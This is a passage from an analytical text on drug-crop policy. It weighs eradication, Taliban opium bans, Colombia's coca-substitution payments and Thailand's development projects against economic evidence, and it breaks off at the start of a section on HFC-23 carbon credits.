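If a payment or a fine persuades one grower to stop, the customers remain and can buy from someone else. The people who make this argument have mostly studied Afghanistan, which produced most of the world's illegal opium until 2022. Mansfield (2016), in *Time to Move on*, called for a development response to opium poppy after fieldwork in 19 consecutive growing seasons. Mansfield argues that farmers give up the crop for good only when they have another income, a market they can reach and some security. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a scholar of insurgency and crime, argues in *Shooting Up* (2010) that destroying crops in contested areas drives growers towards the insurgents who protect them. SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, concluded in 2018 that no counter-drug programme by the United States, its allies or the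 Afghan government had lastingly reduced poppy growing.

Afghan poppy cultivation fell temporarily in some places. *Evidence from the Field*, a briefing paper on the 2006–07 season, presents a decline in the north-eastern province of Badakhshan as a sign that farmers can cut back when economic conditions are right. But by 2024 Badakhshan had nearly 60 per cent of the country's poppy, according to the Afghanistan Analysts Network's *The Fourth Year of the Opium Ban* (2025).

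Household data fit Mansfield's view less well. In the National Risk and Vulnerability Assessment, a national survey, the average poppy-growing family seemed to have a higher income and less debt than the average rural household. This suggests that many growers were not among the country's poorest farmers, though it doesn't refute Mansfield, since the higher income may have come from the poppy.

### The price effect

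The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. Suppose it is −0.5 for opium, and a government destroys enough of the crop to push the price up by 10 per cent. Buyers then take about 5 per cent less, and sellers' revenue, as a multiple of what it was before, is

1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045

The sellers as a group earn 4.5 per cent more from a smaller crop. If the elasticity were −2, sales would fall by 20 per cent and revenue by 12 per cent (1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88). The dividing line is an elasticity of −1, where the higher price and the lost sales roughly cancel out.

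When the government destroys opium fields, the price rises and whoever still has opium to sell gains. Kulick, Caulkins and Kleiman (2011), in *Material Support*, compare suppression to a crop blight, which ruins some farmers and enriches the rest. They apply the same reasoning to buying up the opium crop and to rural development, because anything that reduces the supply raises the price.

The price effect worsens the sums in the case for paying. If suppression elsewhere raises the price of the crop by more than a third, the poor plot in that example, which cost 200 to plant and yielded 150, becomes worth planting even without a payment. The grower on better land, who would have accepted 350 for a harvest worth 300, will refuse once a 20 per cent price rise makes it worth 360. A higher price also increases the gain from offending, so a fine that deterred growers last year may be too small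 this year.

Demand for opium at the farm is unresponsive to price because opium accounts for so little of what heroin users pay. At the prices Kulick and colleagues used, the roughly seven kilograms of opium needed to make a kilogram of heroin cost $910. The markup between an Afghan farm and a British street could be 200-fold. At that markup, doubling the farm price would raise the street price by only about half a per cent, even if traders passed on the extra cost in full. With an elasticity of −0.5 among users, consumption would fall by a quarter of one per cent. Farmers could also replace destroyed fields easily, since poppy occupied less than 5 per cent of Afghanistan's arable land.

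In *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman showed that the less demand or supply responds to price, the more it costs society to cut output further by enforcement. When neither responds much, they argued, a prohibition is not worth enforcing unless consumption does more harm than good, even leaving aside the cost of production. They also found that a tax could reduce consumption more than the best level of enforcement would, even if some sellers went underground to avoid it. Under a tax, the government collects the price increase, whereas under a prohibition the higher price covers sellers' costs of hiding and their risk of punishment.

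Suppression can still reduce consumption. In the first example, buyers bought 5 per cent less. A health ministry might count that as a success, but a general fighting insurgents who tax the crop would count it as a failure, because the sellers now have more money.

### Spraying in Colombia

Colombia's aerial spraying of coca is a good test of penalising the crop itself. In 2006 the government promised not to spray within 10 kilometres of the border with Ecuador, which had objected to the herbicide's possible side effects. Daniel Mejía, Pascual Restrepo and Sandra Rozo used that promise to study the effect of spraying in *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (2015). They compared coca cultivation just inside and just outside the 10-kilometre line, where conditions should have been similar except for the spraying. They also compared how cultivation on the two sides changed over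 time.

Spraying one more hectare reduced coca by 0.022 to 0.03 hectares, so aircraft had to spray 33 to 45 hectares to eliminate one hectare of coca. Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo judged this effect too small for spraying to be a cost-effective way to reduce cocaine production.

If some growers moved their coca into the unsprayed band, the same plants would count as a loss on one side of the line and a gain on the other. The comparison would then exaggerate the effect of spraying, which could be even smaller than estimated. But the estimate comes from a single, remote border region, where replanting may have been easier than elsewhere.

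### Enforcement in Afghanistan before 2010

American spending on Afghan counternarcotics rose from almost nothing in 2003 to $950 million in 2005, then settled at around $600 million a year. One purpose of the spending was to reduce the income of areas under Taliban influence, and Clemens (2013) examines whether it did so in *Evaluating Economic Warfare*.

The answer depends on where the lost opium would have come from. Let m be the share of the opium that Taliban-heavy areas produce, and ρ their share of the opium that enforcement removes. If enforcement removes 1 per cent of the national crop, these areas lose ρ/m per cent of their output, while the price of the rest rises by 1/|ε| per cent, where ε is the elasticity. Their income falls only if the first number is larger than the second, which means

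ρ > m / |ε|

Clemens estimated the price elasticity of demand from a poppy blight that struck southern Afghanistan in 2010 and cut supply without changing demand. His estimates ranged from −0.33 to −0.44. This makes demand far more responsive to price than the heroin arithmetic above implies, perhaps because many buyers live closer to Afghanistan, where the markup is smaller, and because traders can delay buying and sell from their stores.

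In 2004 three Taliban-heavy provinces had 45,000 of Afghanistan's 131,000 hectares of poppy, or about 34 per cent. With an elasticity of −0.4, the threshold is 0.34 / 0.4, so at least 85 per cent of the opium removed would have had to come from Taliban-heavy areas. Clemens put the actual share at one sixth.

He had data on 233 districts that grew poppy in 2004 and graded each by how far the Taliban controlled it. By 2009, 153 of them had stopped growing it, but only a sixth of those were in Taliban-controlled areas. Poppy growing fell in government-held districts and rose in Taliban-heavy ones, and the national total did not fall. Farmers' opium income in Taliban-heavy districts rose from $240 million in 2004 to $580 million in 2010.

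Causation might have run the other way, with opium money helping the Taliban take over districts where poppy was spreading. To rule this out, Clemens predicted Taliban influence from each district's ethnic make-up before the enforcement campaign, which later planting could not have changed. The relationship held, but this is not conclusive, because the Pashtun districts of the south may differ from the rest in climate, irrigation or access to smuggling routes as well as in loyalty.

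Enforcement can't account for the whole increase in farm income, because the blight had raised prices in 2010. The money also went to farmers, not to insurgents. Clemens cites fieldwork by Mansfield in central Helmand, a southern province, which put direct Taliban collections at about 2 per cent. At that rate, an extra $340 million in farm income would have given the Taliban about $7 million, besides anything they took from traders.

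In the districts Clemens studied, penalties led many farmers to stop growing poppy where the government could carry out its threats. Among farmers who gave up poppy in 2011, 23 per cent cited the government's ban as their reason, and another 20 per cent cited fear of the government or of eradication. The policy failed because the government controlled only part of the country, and farmers elsewhere had the land and a reason to plant more.

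### Two Taliban bans

The Taliban twice banned poppy growing, and both bans cut the crop far more than any foreign-funded programme in Afghanistan did. Under the first ban, announced in 2000, the crop fell from about 82,000 hectares to about 8,000 in a year, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and the price of opium rose roughly tenfold. Kulick and colleagues point out that heroin exports fell by much less than cultivation, because traders had opium in storage. The invasion of late 2001 removed the government that had issued the ban, so nobody can tell how long the ban would otherwise have lasted. By 2002, when Britain was paying farmers to destroy their poppy, the crop was back to about 74,000 hectares.

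The second ban is a better test. The Taliban announced it in April 2022, when that year's crop was already in the fields, and began enforcing it with the next crop. The table gives UNODC's estimates from its *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) and other surveys. ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio pese al veto* (2026) reports the latest.

| Year | Poppy (hectares) | Opium (tonnes) | Price per kilogram |
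|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | under $100 before the ban |
| 2023 | about 10,800 | about 330 | $408 (August) |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | about $730 (first half) |
| 2025 | about 10,200 | about 300 | about $570 |
| 2026 | 43,300 | about 1,500 | about $500 |

Afghanistan's opium harvest fell by 95 per cent in one season while the price was soaring, which is the strongest evidence that penalties can work while the activity pays. Rhein-Zeitung (2026) reports that the Taliban gave most farmers neither compensation nor another livelihood. The Taliban did not have to destroy most of the crop. UNODC's *Afghanistan Drug Insights Volume 2* (2024) attributes the low harvest mainly to farmers who chose not to plant. In Becker's terms, growers thought punishment was likely and heavy enough to outweigh even a much larger gain.

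The ban does fit one part of the sceptics' case, the condition of security, because the Taliban controlled the countryside and the previous government had not. But the Taliban sustained the ban for at least three seasons without the other conditions, markets and alternative income.

Observers disagree about how closely farmers kept to the ban. UNODC reported a small rise in cultivation in 2024, while USIP's *Understanding the Implications of the Taliban’s Opium Ban in Afghanistan* prefers satellite estimates by the mapping firm Alcis, which show a sharp fall that year. By either estimate, the crop was a small fraction of its size before the ban.

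### Who gained and who lost

When the supply of opium fell by 95 per cent, its price rose from under $100 a kilogram to a peak of several hundred dollars, but the value of the harvest dropped. KabulNow's *UN Reports 30% Increase in Opium Production in Afghanistan in 2024* (2024) puts that value at $260 million, 80 per cent below 2022. With an elasticity of −0.4, the price should have risen far more and made the few remaining growers rich.

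Stocks probably explain most of the difference. Buyers could still get opium from earlier harvests, so much of the extra money from higher prices went to people who had stored opium rather than to growers. A stock of 100 kilograms was worth less than $10,000 before the ban and about $73,000 in the first half of 2024. Farmers who had sold their harvest each year to pay their debts gained nothing from this increase.

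By 2026, sales by the traders who buy opium from growers had returned to about their 2018 to 2021 average, although the traders sold perhaps a quarter as much opium. Their sales at the first stage of the market came to an estimated $525 million, up from $134 million the year before. UNODC cautions that this figure measures traders' takings, not farmers' earnings.

Jafarov and Singh (2025), in *Harvesting Hunger*, estimate how the ban affected hunger in rural households. They used repeated household surveys by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to compare districts that had grown any poppy before the ban with districts that had grown none. They classed a household as extremely food insecure if it answered yes to more than half of eight questions about going without food. In the poppy districts, the share of such households rose by 17.3 percentage points relative to the other districts,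 from roughly 70 per cent.

The two groups had followed similar trends before the ban, and the result held with controls for rain and temperature. If anything, the estimate may be too low, because labourers from districts without poppy who used to travel for the harvest would also have lost wages. That would make the comparison group worse off and hide part of the damage.

The increase in hunger was largest at first and then faded, except on land unsuited to grain, where households had the fewest other crops to grow. Hunger there stayed high. Families ate fewer meals, cut their portions, and lost livestock, and some moved elsewhere in the country. Households on land that could grow wheat showed no such increase. Food prices did not rise more in poppy districts than in others, so Jafarov and Singh conclude that the harm came from lost income.

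### Where the poppy went

Poppy growing moved north-east within Afghanistan. The southern provinces had dominated for two decades, but by 2026 the north-east had about three-quarters of the country's poppy. Some of this shift reflects uneven enforcement, since officials applied the ban loosely in Badakhshan until 2024.

Growers also crossed borders. Mansfield (2026), in *The return of the Golden Crescent?*, describes farmers from south-western Afghanistan planting poppy in Pakistan and Iran, including large drip-irrigated plots in Iran's Sistan Balochistan province. He ties the move directly to the Taliban's restrictions. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Migrating Poppy Cultivation* recounts that high prices after the first Taliban ban had also made poppy attractive again in Pakistan, where cultivation had fallen from about 9,441 hectares in 1992 to 213 in 2001.

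The evidence for displacement further afield is weaker. Myanmar became the world's largest opium producer in 2023, and its poppy area grew from 45,200 hectares in 2024 to 53,100 in 2025. But UN News (2025) dates the upward trend from 2020, two years before the Afghan ban, and describes poppy there as a crop driven by conflict. High prices may have added to a rise that would have happened anyway. Authorities in India and Pakistan destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, up from 5,868 in 2022, but a bigger eradication campaign could explain this without any increase in planting.

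Opium production elsewhere did not offset the fall in Afghanistan's output, at least in the ban's first years. Myanmar produced a little over 1,000 tonnes in 2023, compared with Afghanistan's 6,200 the year before the ban took hold. KabulNow (2026), summarising UNODC's annual World Drug Report, says that no country had made up the shortfall.

The ban took time to affect users because traders still had stored opium to sell. UNODC saw early signs in 2026 that less heroin was reaching Europe. Admissions for heroin treatment had already fallen in 17 of the 19 countries with figures for 2024, but traders were still selling their stocks then, so the ban may have had little to do with it. A fall in heroin supply also may not reduce harm. Amu TV (2026) reports UNODC's concern that traffickers and users will turn to synthetic opioids, which are more dangerous and need no poppy fields. That would be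 displacement to another method, which can't be detected by measuring the area under poppy.

### The return of planting in 2026

The fourfold increase in 2026 was the first large one since the ban took effect. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Opium Production Rises Fivefold in 2026, UNODC* (2026) reports that farmers hid small plots among cereals, planted inside walled compounds and staggered their harvests to escape detection. A heavy penalty encourages this kind of concealment. In Badakhshan, eradication set off protests in May and June, and several people died.

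Taliban officials say the real area was about half of UNODC's figure because UNODC failed to subtract 22,000 hectares the Taliban had destroyed. UNODC replies that its estimate already allows for eradication. Even if the officials are right, about 21,000 hectares remained, twice the 2025 area.

Better rain also raised the yield, from 29 to about 34 kilograms per hectare, so the jump in production overstates the change in farmers' behaviour. The 43,300 hectares under cultivation is less than a fifth of the area in 2022. UNODC considers it too early to call this a resurgence, according to The New Indian Express' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation despite Taliban ban* (2026). Coercion has so far suppressed most of the crop for four seasons, but it is becoming less effective and has done farmers great harm.

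*Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) draws on Afghanistan Analysts Network interviews in which farmers blamed debts, a shortage of water and poor returns from legal crops. Some had tried cotton. Its price fell by about two-thirds after Pakistan closed the border in late 2025, cutting off a major buyer, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Orchards and nuts, which aid agencies recommend, take years to produce a crop.

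Eradication itself may push farmers back to poppy. Shinwari and Herzfeld (2026), in *Eradication and livelihoods*, surveyed 616 farm households in eastern Afghanistan between November 2024 and January 2025. Households that had experienced eradication were 13.2 per cent more inclined to grow poppy than other households. Debt and a lack of other work were also associated with more poppy growing, while credit, irrigation and advice from agricultural services were associated with less.

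Committed growers would report more eradication even if it had no effect on what they planted, because eradication teams go where the poppy is. A household that has never grown poppy can't have lost a crop to the teams, but they will eventually reach one that plants every year, whatever the risk. Eradication may also lead farmers to plant more poppy. A farmer who borrows to plant and then loses the crop still owes the money, and poppy may be the quickest way to repay it. Shinwari and Herzfeld's models allow for differences such as debt, but a single survey can't show what the same farmers would have planted without eradication. A comparison like the one along Colombia's unsprayed border band would be more convincing.

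The survey also can't measure deterrence among neighbours. A farmer who sees a team plough up the next field may decide not to plant, and he will appear in the data as a non-grower with no experience of eradication. Eradication could therefore make the farmers it hits more determined to grow poppy and still reduce the total grown. The 13.2 per cent figure is only a reason to doubt that destroying a farmer's crop persuades him to give up poppy.

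The associations with credit and irrigation fit Mansfield's view, though agencies may have offered these services where farmers were already leaving poppy. UNODC found more direct evidence that the income is hard to replace. In Badakhshan and two other northern provinces, an average of 85 per cent of households that had given up poppy said they had replaced none or only part of the income from it (Euronews, 2025).

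The ban also made legal crops less attractive by multiplying the price of opium. In 2023 a hectare of wheat brought in about $770 and a hectare of poppy about $10,000. Before the ban, when opium sold for under $100 a kilogram, a hectare of poppy yielding about 27 kilograms would have brought in less than $2,700.

The Taliban government now accepts part of the sceptics' argument. It told the news agency AFP that the ban could not last on its own and needed programmes to provide other livelihoods and jobs, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН* (2026). The government is short of foreign aid and has an obvious motive for saying so, but the 2026 harvest supports the claim. UNODC put the cost of such programmes at about $500 million in 2025. If they persuade farmers to give up poppy while demand stays the same and the stocks run down, the price will rise again, and the programmes will have to offer farmers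 more to keep them from going back.

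## Payments to growers of coca and opium poppy

Colombia provides the best evidence of how large a payment scheme's anticipation effect can be. In a press release on 16 May 2014, the government and the FARC promised "material and intangible welfare conditions" for people affected by illicit crops, in particular the poor communities that lived off them. They did not specify amounts or municipalities.

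Mejía and colleagues argue that the word "material" led farmers to expect cash. The government's negotiators opposed individual payments for the rest of the talks, and the final agreement of 2016 did not mention them. But the substitution programme, known by its Spanish initials PNIS, paid growers in cash when it began in 2017. Farmers who had planted coca because of the press release were right to expect cash. They had also taken little risk, since they could still have sold the leaf if the government had never paid.

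### Measuring the response

To estimate the effect of the announcement, Mejía and colleagues needed to know where farmers had the most reason to respond to it. They used two measures for each of about 1,100 municipalities. One was an index of how well coca grows there, based on a survey of 1,678 coca farmers. The researchers related the farmers' reported yields to altitude, soil and rainfall.

The other measure was the chance that the programme would come to the municipality. Mejía and colleagues estimated this using the list of 77 municipalities that the government declared eligible in 2017. They predicted whether a municipality would be on the list from its poverty and the amount of coca it had. Farmers already knew both in 2014, and the press release had pointed to them. The average predicted chance was 5 per cent.

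They then used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose coca grows from 10 hectares to 30 in a municipality with a strong reason to respond, and from 4 hectares to 9 in one with a weak reason. The increases are 20 and 5, so the estimated effect is 15. With many municipalities and years, the calculation becomes

y = a + d + β(A × T) + controls + error

Here y is the coca area per 1,000 hectares of land, a is the municipality's usual level, and d is anything that affected its whole department (Colombia's equivalent of a province) that year. A is 0 before the announcement and 1 afterwards, and T is one of the two measures. β is the extra growth in municipalities with more reason to respond.

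In the 2019 version of the paper, a municipality one standard deviation above the average in suitability gained an extra 0.30 hectares of coca per 1,000 hectares of land, slightly more than the average municipality had before the announcement. Where the predicted chance of joining the programme was 5.5 per cent instead of 5, the extra gain was 0.14 hectares, about half the average before the announcement. The gap between the groups was steady from 2011 to 2013 and then widened every year, though more slowly in 2018.

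In the version published in 2023, Mejía and colleagues state the conclusion more forcefully, arguing that the announcement offset almost 20 years of American-backed efforts against the drug trade. The surge was large enough to do so, because Colombia had cut its coca from 163,000 hectares in 2000 to 48,000 in 2012, and by 2017 it had more than in 2000. But β measures only how much faster coca spread in some municipalities than in others, not the announcement's share of the national increase of about 123,000 hectares.

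Gelvez and Angarita Serrano (2024), in *Incentives war*, attribute an average of 791 extra hectares per municipality to the announcement, or 40,341 hectares in all, which they put at about 53 per cent of the surge in the following year. However, they date the announcement to after the peace agreement of late 2016. UNODC had already counted 69,000 hectares at the end of 2014, 96,000 a year later and 146,000 at the end of 2016, so about four-fifths of the increase came earlier. The 53 per cent figure also implies a surge of 76,000 hectares, which is close to the increase over the two years to the end of 2017 and about three times the increase in 2017 alone. Their study supports the view that growers responded to the programme, but its total is hard to tie to the 2014 press release.

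A third study, *Coca-Based Local Growth and Its Socio-Environmental Impacts in Colombia* (Marín-Llanes, Fernández and colleagues, 2025), examines the tenth of municipalities with the highest predicted chance of joining the programme. It finds that coca there rose by 127 per cent of its earlier average within a year of the announcement, and fivefold by 2019. The study predicts the chance of joining from poverty and earlier coca, as Mejía and colleagues do, so its result adds less than that of a study with a different source of comparison would.

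### Rival explanations for the surge

Juan Manuel Santos, the president who had negotiated the peace agreement, conceded to Colombia's Constitutional Court in March 2019 that the announcement had created a perverse incentive. He also blamed the surge on a weaker peso, lower gold prices, and armed groups moving into territory that the FARC had left. His successor, Iván Duque, wanted to resume aerial spraying, which the government had suspended in 2015. Many supporters of spraying held that the suspension had caused the surge.

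The ban on aerial spraying is the least convincing of these explanations. Coca was already spreading in 2014, before spraying stopped. Between 2007 and 2013, the government cut the area it sprayed from 150,000 hectares to 48,000, yet coca halved as the authorities turned to seizing cocaine and destroying laboratories. When Mejía and colleagues allowed for how heavily each municipality had been sprayed before the ban, their estimates hardly changed.

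They also tested how well each explanation predicted where coca spread between 2013 and 2018. Their two measures together accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between municipalities, compared with 11 per cent for the FARC's presence and 6 per cent for earlier spraying. This comparison favours the announcement as an explanation, because one of the measures includes how much coca a municipality already had. Coca could have spread fastest where it was already common for other reasons, such as established buyers and experienced growers.

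Changes in the peso and the gold price are harder to rule out as explanations. Cocaine earns dollars, so when the peso loses value, traders can pay more pesos for the same leaf. When gold is cheap, people who might have mined it have more reason to grow coca. Both changes affected the whole country, and the term d removes their average effect on each department. But farmers with good coca land would have responded most to either a better price or the promise of a payment, so a difference-in-differences comparison based on suitability can't separate the two effects.

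Some evidence does favour the announcement over prices as the explanation. The predicted chance of joining the programme still mattered after Mejía and colleagues allowed for suitability, and the two measures were almost unrelated. Growers also seem to have had the payments in mind. Marín-Llanes and colleagues cite surveys in which households believed a larger coca field would bring greater benefits, and families who enrolled tended to declare nearly twice the area they had.

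Mejía and colleagues discuss a rival explanation, that the FARC may have helped to spread the news by going back to the villages it controlled and urging people to plant, assuring them that benefits would follow. Allowing for the FARC's earlier presence barely changed the estimates, so the surge was not confined to its territory. However, Marín-Llanes and colleagues found the largest economic effects where the FARC was present and the chance of joining the programme was high. The guerrillas' encouragement would still have depended on the announcement, since they were telling farmers about money that the government had appeared to promise.

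The announcement probably caused a substantial part of the surge. None of the three studies includes a comparison that also rules out the effect of higher coca earnings, so they don't establish that the announcement caused nearly all of it.

### Why protected areas saw less new coca

Coca also spread inside national parks, indigenous reserves and communal lands, but more slowly. For each standard deviation of suitability, Mejía and colleagues estimate an increase of 72 per cent in these protected areas and 152 per cent elsewhere, relative to each group's average before the announcement. The government had never allowed spraying in the protected areas, so the end of spraying cannot explain the increase there.

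Mejía and colleagues suggest that the authorities monitored protected land more closely. Park rangers report illegal activity to the central government, and someone who patrols an area regularly can tell a new coca field from an old one. If so, local monitoring partly served the purpose of a register of existing growers. Mejía and colleagues recommend measuring coca at a very local level before any such scheme begins and attaching conditions to the payments.

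Indigenous and communal lands also have their own authorities, who may have discouraged planting for reasons unrelated to the state. Some parks may be too far from roads and buyers for coca to be worth growing. Farmers on protected land still planted a good deal more coca than before the announcement. The comparison shows that the announcement had a weaker effect there, but it cannot separate these possible causes.

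### What the programme paid

PNIS reached only 56 municipalities, about 23 per cent of those that had coca in 2013. Once inspectors verified that a family had uprooted its coca, the government owed the family a package of cash and goods over two years. Marín-Llanes and colleagues valued the package at about $9,500, slightly less than Crisis Group's figure.

The government owed this sum to each household regardless of the size of its field, so a family with a tenth of a hectare could qualify for as much as a family with three. Such a rule gives existing growers little reason to expand but gives newcomers a strong reason to plant a small plot. The farmers who expected more money for more coca were wrong about the eventual terms, which the government had not yet published when they were planting.

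According to Mejía and colleagues, the 100,000 families who had enrolled by mid-2019 had removed over 30,000 hectares of coca, or about 0.3 hectares each on average, with very little replanting. Paying every family the full amount would have cost about $950 million, or nearly $32,000 per hectare. The area removed was about a quarter of the increase in the area under coca between 2013 and 2017. Farmers may have planted some of the removed coca because of the programme, in which case removing it only undid the programme's own damage.

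Marín-Llanes and colleagues report that by 2019 the government had paid only 0.82 per cent of households the promised transfers in full. The other families were still waiting for instalments that they would have lost by replanting, so the low rate of replanting is weak evidence that the money had replaced coca as an income.

Mongabay's *Colombia's coca substitution program failing to help farmers or slow deforestation* (2024) reports that few of the promises had been met after seven years, although the agreement set a two-year timetable. The area planted with coca nationally grew from about 204,000 hectares in 2021 to 230,000 in 2022. But most coca municipalities were never in the programme, so this increase does not show that its participants went back to growing coca.

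Researchers at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá evaluated PNIS for the university's centre on security and drugs. Their report, CESED (2024), recommends closing the programme in the short term and designing a new one to transform coca-growing areas as a whole. It also notes that Colombia has run alternative development programmes in different forms since 1996. Farmers therefore had some reason in 2014 to believe that the government would pay growers, and they have as much reason to expect another offer after PNIS. The late payments may have weakened their belief that the government will pay. If so, they would plant less coca in anticipation of the next scheme, but they would also be less willing to uproot it in return for a promise.

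While it lasted, the surge brought money to some of the poorest parts of the country. Colombia has no official figures for economic output by municipality, so Marín-Llanes and colleagues used satellite images of lights at night to estimate that the surge raised municipal output by between 2.8 and 10.5 per cent. School attendance also rose, perhaps because families no longer needed their children's earnings. But deforestation rates rose by 77.5 per cent, and local tax revenue did not increase. A sponsor that counts only hectares of coca will miss both the gains to farmers and the loss of forest.

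### The killing of local leaders

A voluntary programme needs people who will sign agreements in public and persuade their neighbours to do the same. In Colombia these were often social leaders (the heads of village councils and other community organisers). They became easy to identify, both for the government and for armed groups that wanted the coca trade to continue.

*The killing of social leaders* (2022) estimates that PNIS raised the rate of killings of social leaders by 481 per cent and the probability of a killing by 122 per cent. The effect was larger where leaders opposed the spread of illicit crops. Most municipalities have no such killings in most years, so a few deaths can produce a large percentage increase.

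Another study, *Killing Social Leaders for Territorial Control*, attributes the violence to the peace process itself. Killings surged after the FARC declared a permanent ceasefire during the negotiations. Armed groups outside the talks moved into areas the FARC had controlled and killed leaders who could have organised resistance. The killings were worse where the courts were inefficient and where people who had lost land in the war were applying to get it back.

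The two explanations are compatible. The ceasefire, which began in December 2014, opened territory to new groups. PNIS then gave those groups a further reason to attack anyone organising farmers to give up coca. It is hard to say how many deaths each caused, because the programme went to places with a lot of coca, and the FARC had been strong in many of them.

Alvarez (2025), in *The Economic Spoiler's Incentive*, tries to isolate the programme's effect on violence by looking at all homicides. He focuses on FARC dissidents, the guerrillas who rejected the peace agreement and stayed in the drug trade. In municipalities where they were present, the monthly homicide rate jumped after the agreement by 2.8 per 100,000 people if the municipality was in PNIS and by 1.9 if it was not. Alvarez concludes that the programme made civilians targets.

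His figures don't establish this. Both jumps are clear, but the difference between them is about 0.9, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. In his later tests, which add controls for schooling, population and other local conditions, PNIS is associated with more homicides in some coca municipalities and fewer in others. He has much stronger evidence that violence rose where dissidents were competing for coca, with or without the programme.

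Studies also disagree about whether the coca boom made coca-growing municipalities more violent. Mejía and colleagues find that in 2018, armed groups other than the FARC were more likely to commit violence in municipalities suited to coca. Marín-Llanes and colleagues find no significant increase in homicides, victims of the conflict or the presence of armed groups. The findings may differ partly because the FARC, which had committed much of the earlier violence, was leaving the war, so attacks by other groups could have increased without raising the total.

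Killing a social leader can also reverse what the payments achieve. Orbegozo-Rodríguez (2021), in *Consequences Of Violence Against Social Leaders In Colombia*, finds that the area under coca in the municipalities studied between 2012 and 2018 increased after the first killings. A government that pays farmers to stop growing coca therefore has to protect them and their representatives from their former buyers, and a calculation of payments per hectare omits the cost of that protection.

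### Colombian policy since 2022

Gustavo Petro, who became president in August 2022, relied on voluntary substitution even more than Santos had. Latin America Reports' *Can Colombia avert US drug de-certification?* describes his policy as an attempt to bring legal crops and social investment to growers while seizing traffickers' cocaine. Coca cultivation reached a record 253,000 hectares in 2023, and Colombia's potential cocaine output rose by 50 per cent in a year, to 2,600 tonnes.

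Petro's policy can't have caused all of this increase, because coca was already spreading before he took office. Isacson's *Crisis and Opportunity*, a study for the research and advocacy group WOLA, describes a sharp and prolonged fall in the price of coca that coincided with the record and left poor rural areas in a humanitarian crisis. Isacson considers twelve possible causes of the fall and finds some more convincing than others.

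Falling prices make it cheaper to persuade a farmer to give up coca, since he loses less by agreeing, but they also make it harder to know what the payment has achieved. Petro's government later announced that growers had replaced 26,000 hectares, about a tenth of the area under coca in 2023, according to Colombia One's *Colombia Announces Substitution of 26,000 Hectares of Illicit Crops*. Some of those fields might have gone out of use anyway if nobody was buying the leaf, so the reduction caused by the payments could be much smaller. The figure also comes from the government that ran the policy.

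The Trump administration, meanwhile, began striking boats that it accused of carrying drugs. Schlenker (2026) argues in *Demilitarizing Counternarcotics* that such strikes are far less productive than security combined with a state presence, the rule of law and alternatives that growers can live on. PNIS promised an alternative but came with little security or state presence, so its record is not a fair test of the whole combination.

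Petro left office in August 2026. Families still owed instalments under his agreements or PNIS now depend on a government that did not make those promises. Any offer his successor makes to new growers will be less believable if those debts remain unpaid.

### Britain's offer to Afghan farmers

In 2002 Britain funded compensated eradication in Afghanistan, at $350 for each jerib (about a fifth of a hectare) of poppy that farmers or officials destroyed, or roughly $1,750 a hectare. Poppy growing rebounded that year from the first Taliban ban, but the rebound does not by itself show that farmers had planted for the money.

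The payments that began in April 2002 could not have caused that year's rebound in Afghan poppy growing, because the crop was nearly ready to harvest by then. Farmers sow most of their poppy in autumn and harvest it in spring, and they had sown the 2002 crop around the time the Taliban government was collapsing. High opium prices and the end of the Taliban's ban are enough to explain the rebound, which brought the crop back almost to its earlier size.

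Farmers could have responded to the offer when they next sowed, in the autumn of 2002. UNODC counted about 80,000 hectares of poppy in 2003, only 8 per cent more than the year before. In Helmand, one of the provinces where officials had offered the payments, the area fell by about half, whereas an entry effect should have increased it. The scheme may not have caused the fall, since farmers may have been responding to threats, prices or the weather. The national total rose to 131,000 hectares in 2004, after the compensation had ended.

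The payment was also too small to be a likely motive for planting. UNODC put the gross income from a hectare of poppy in 2002 at about $16,000, nine times the compensation. A farmer would therefore plant for the harvest and treat the payment as partial insurance in case the authorities destroyed the crop. Such insurance can encourage some planting by reducing the loss, but only if the farmer trusts the government to pay.

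Many farmers had little reason to trust officials, who they said had destroyed their poppy and never paid them. Those who had borrowed to plant still owed money, so the failure to pay may have done more than the offer itself to bring farmers back to growing poppy.

A larger budget would not have solved this. Paying for the whole 2002 crop at the official rate would have cost about $130 million, but the new government had no reliable land records and little control over the provincial officials who handed out the cash. A higher rate would have attracted more growers and more officials who wanted to keep the money.

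### Thailand's slower approach

Thailand has a better record with opium poppy. Farmers in its northern hills grew an estimated 18,000 hectares in the mid-1960s and less than 1,000 by 2000. The king founded a development project for the hill villages in 1969, and foreign donors later paid for others. These projects introduced fruit, vegetables, coffee and flowers, and brought roads and buyers for the new crops. The government began large-scale eradication only in the mid-1980s.

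Colombia's programme asked growers to uproot their coca first and build a new income afterwards. Felbab-Brown (2020) recommends that Colombia delay eradication until the alternatives produce a sustainable income, and expects the effort to take well over 15 years. She would concentrate the money in selected zones and gradually connect them. Growers outside those zones might then plant more coca in the hope of being chosen next, as Colombians seem to have done in 2014. Thailand's projects reduced this temptation because they mainly provided roads, training and markets, which a farmer could not obtain by planting more poppy.

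Thailand also had advantages that no payment scheme could have given Colombia. Poppy was a minor crop and the economy was growing quickly, so young people from the hills could find other work. The army and police could reach the villages, and by the time eradication began, no large insurgency was funding itself with opium. There is no comparable set of Thai hill villages without the projects, so researchers cannot tell how much of the decline came from roads, eradication or economic growth.

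Some poppy growing may also have moved to Myanmar and Laos, which went on producing opium for the region while Thailand's crop shrank. Thai traffickers could buy it across the border. Drug users in Thailand turned increasingly to heroin and later to methamphetamine. The programme ended most poppy growing in Thailand without making the farmers destitute, but it did not stop drugs from reaching users.

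## Rewards for each unit destroyed

Growers who planted coca in the hope of a payment had to clear land, wait months for a crop and trust the government to pay. Some harmful items can be made much more quickly. The best evidence that people make such items to collect a reward for destroying them comes from factories that earned carbon credits for burning a waste gas.

### Carbon credits for HFC-23

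HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick coatings. Operators can make less of it by adjusting the process, and can burn nearly all of the rest.

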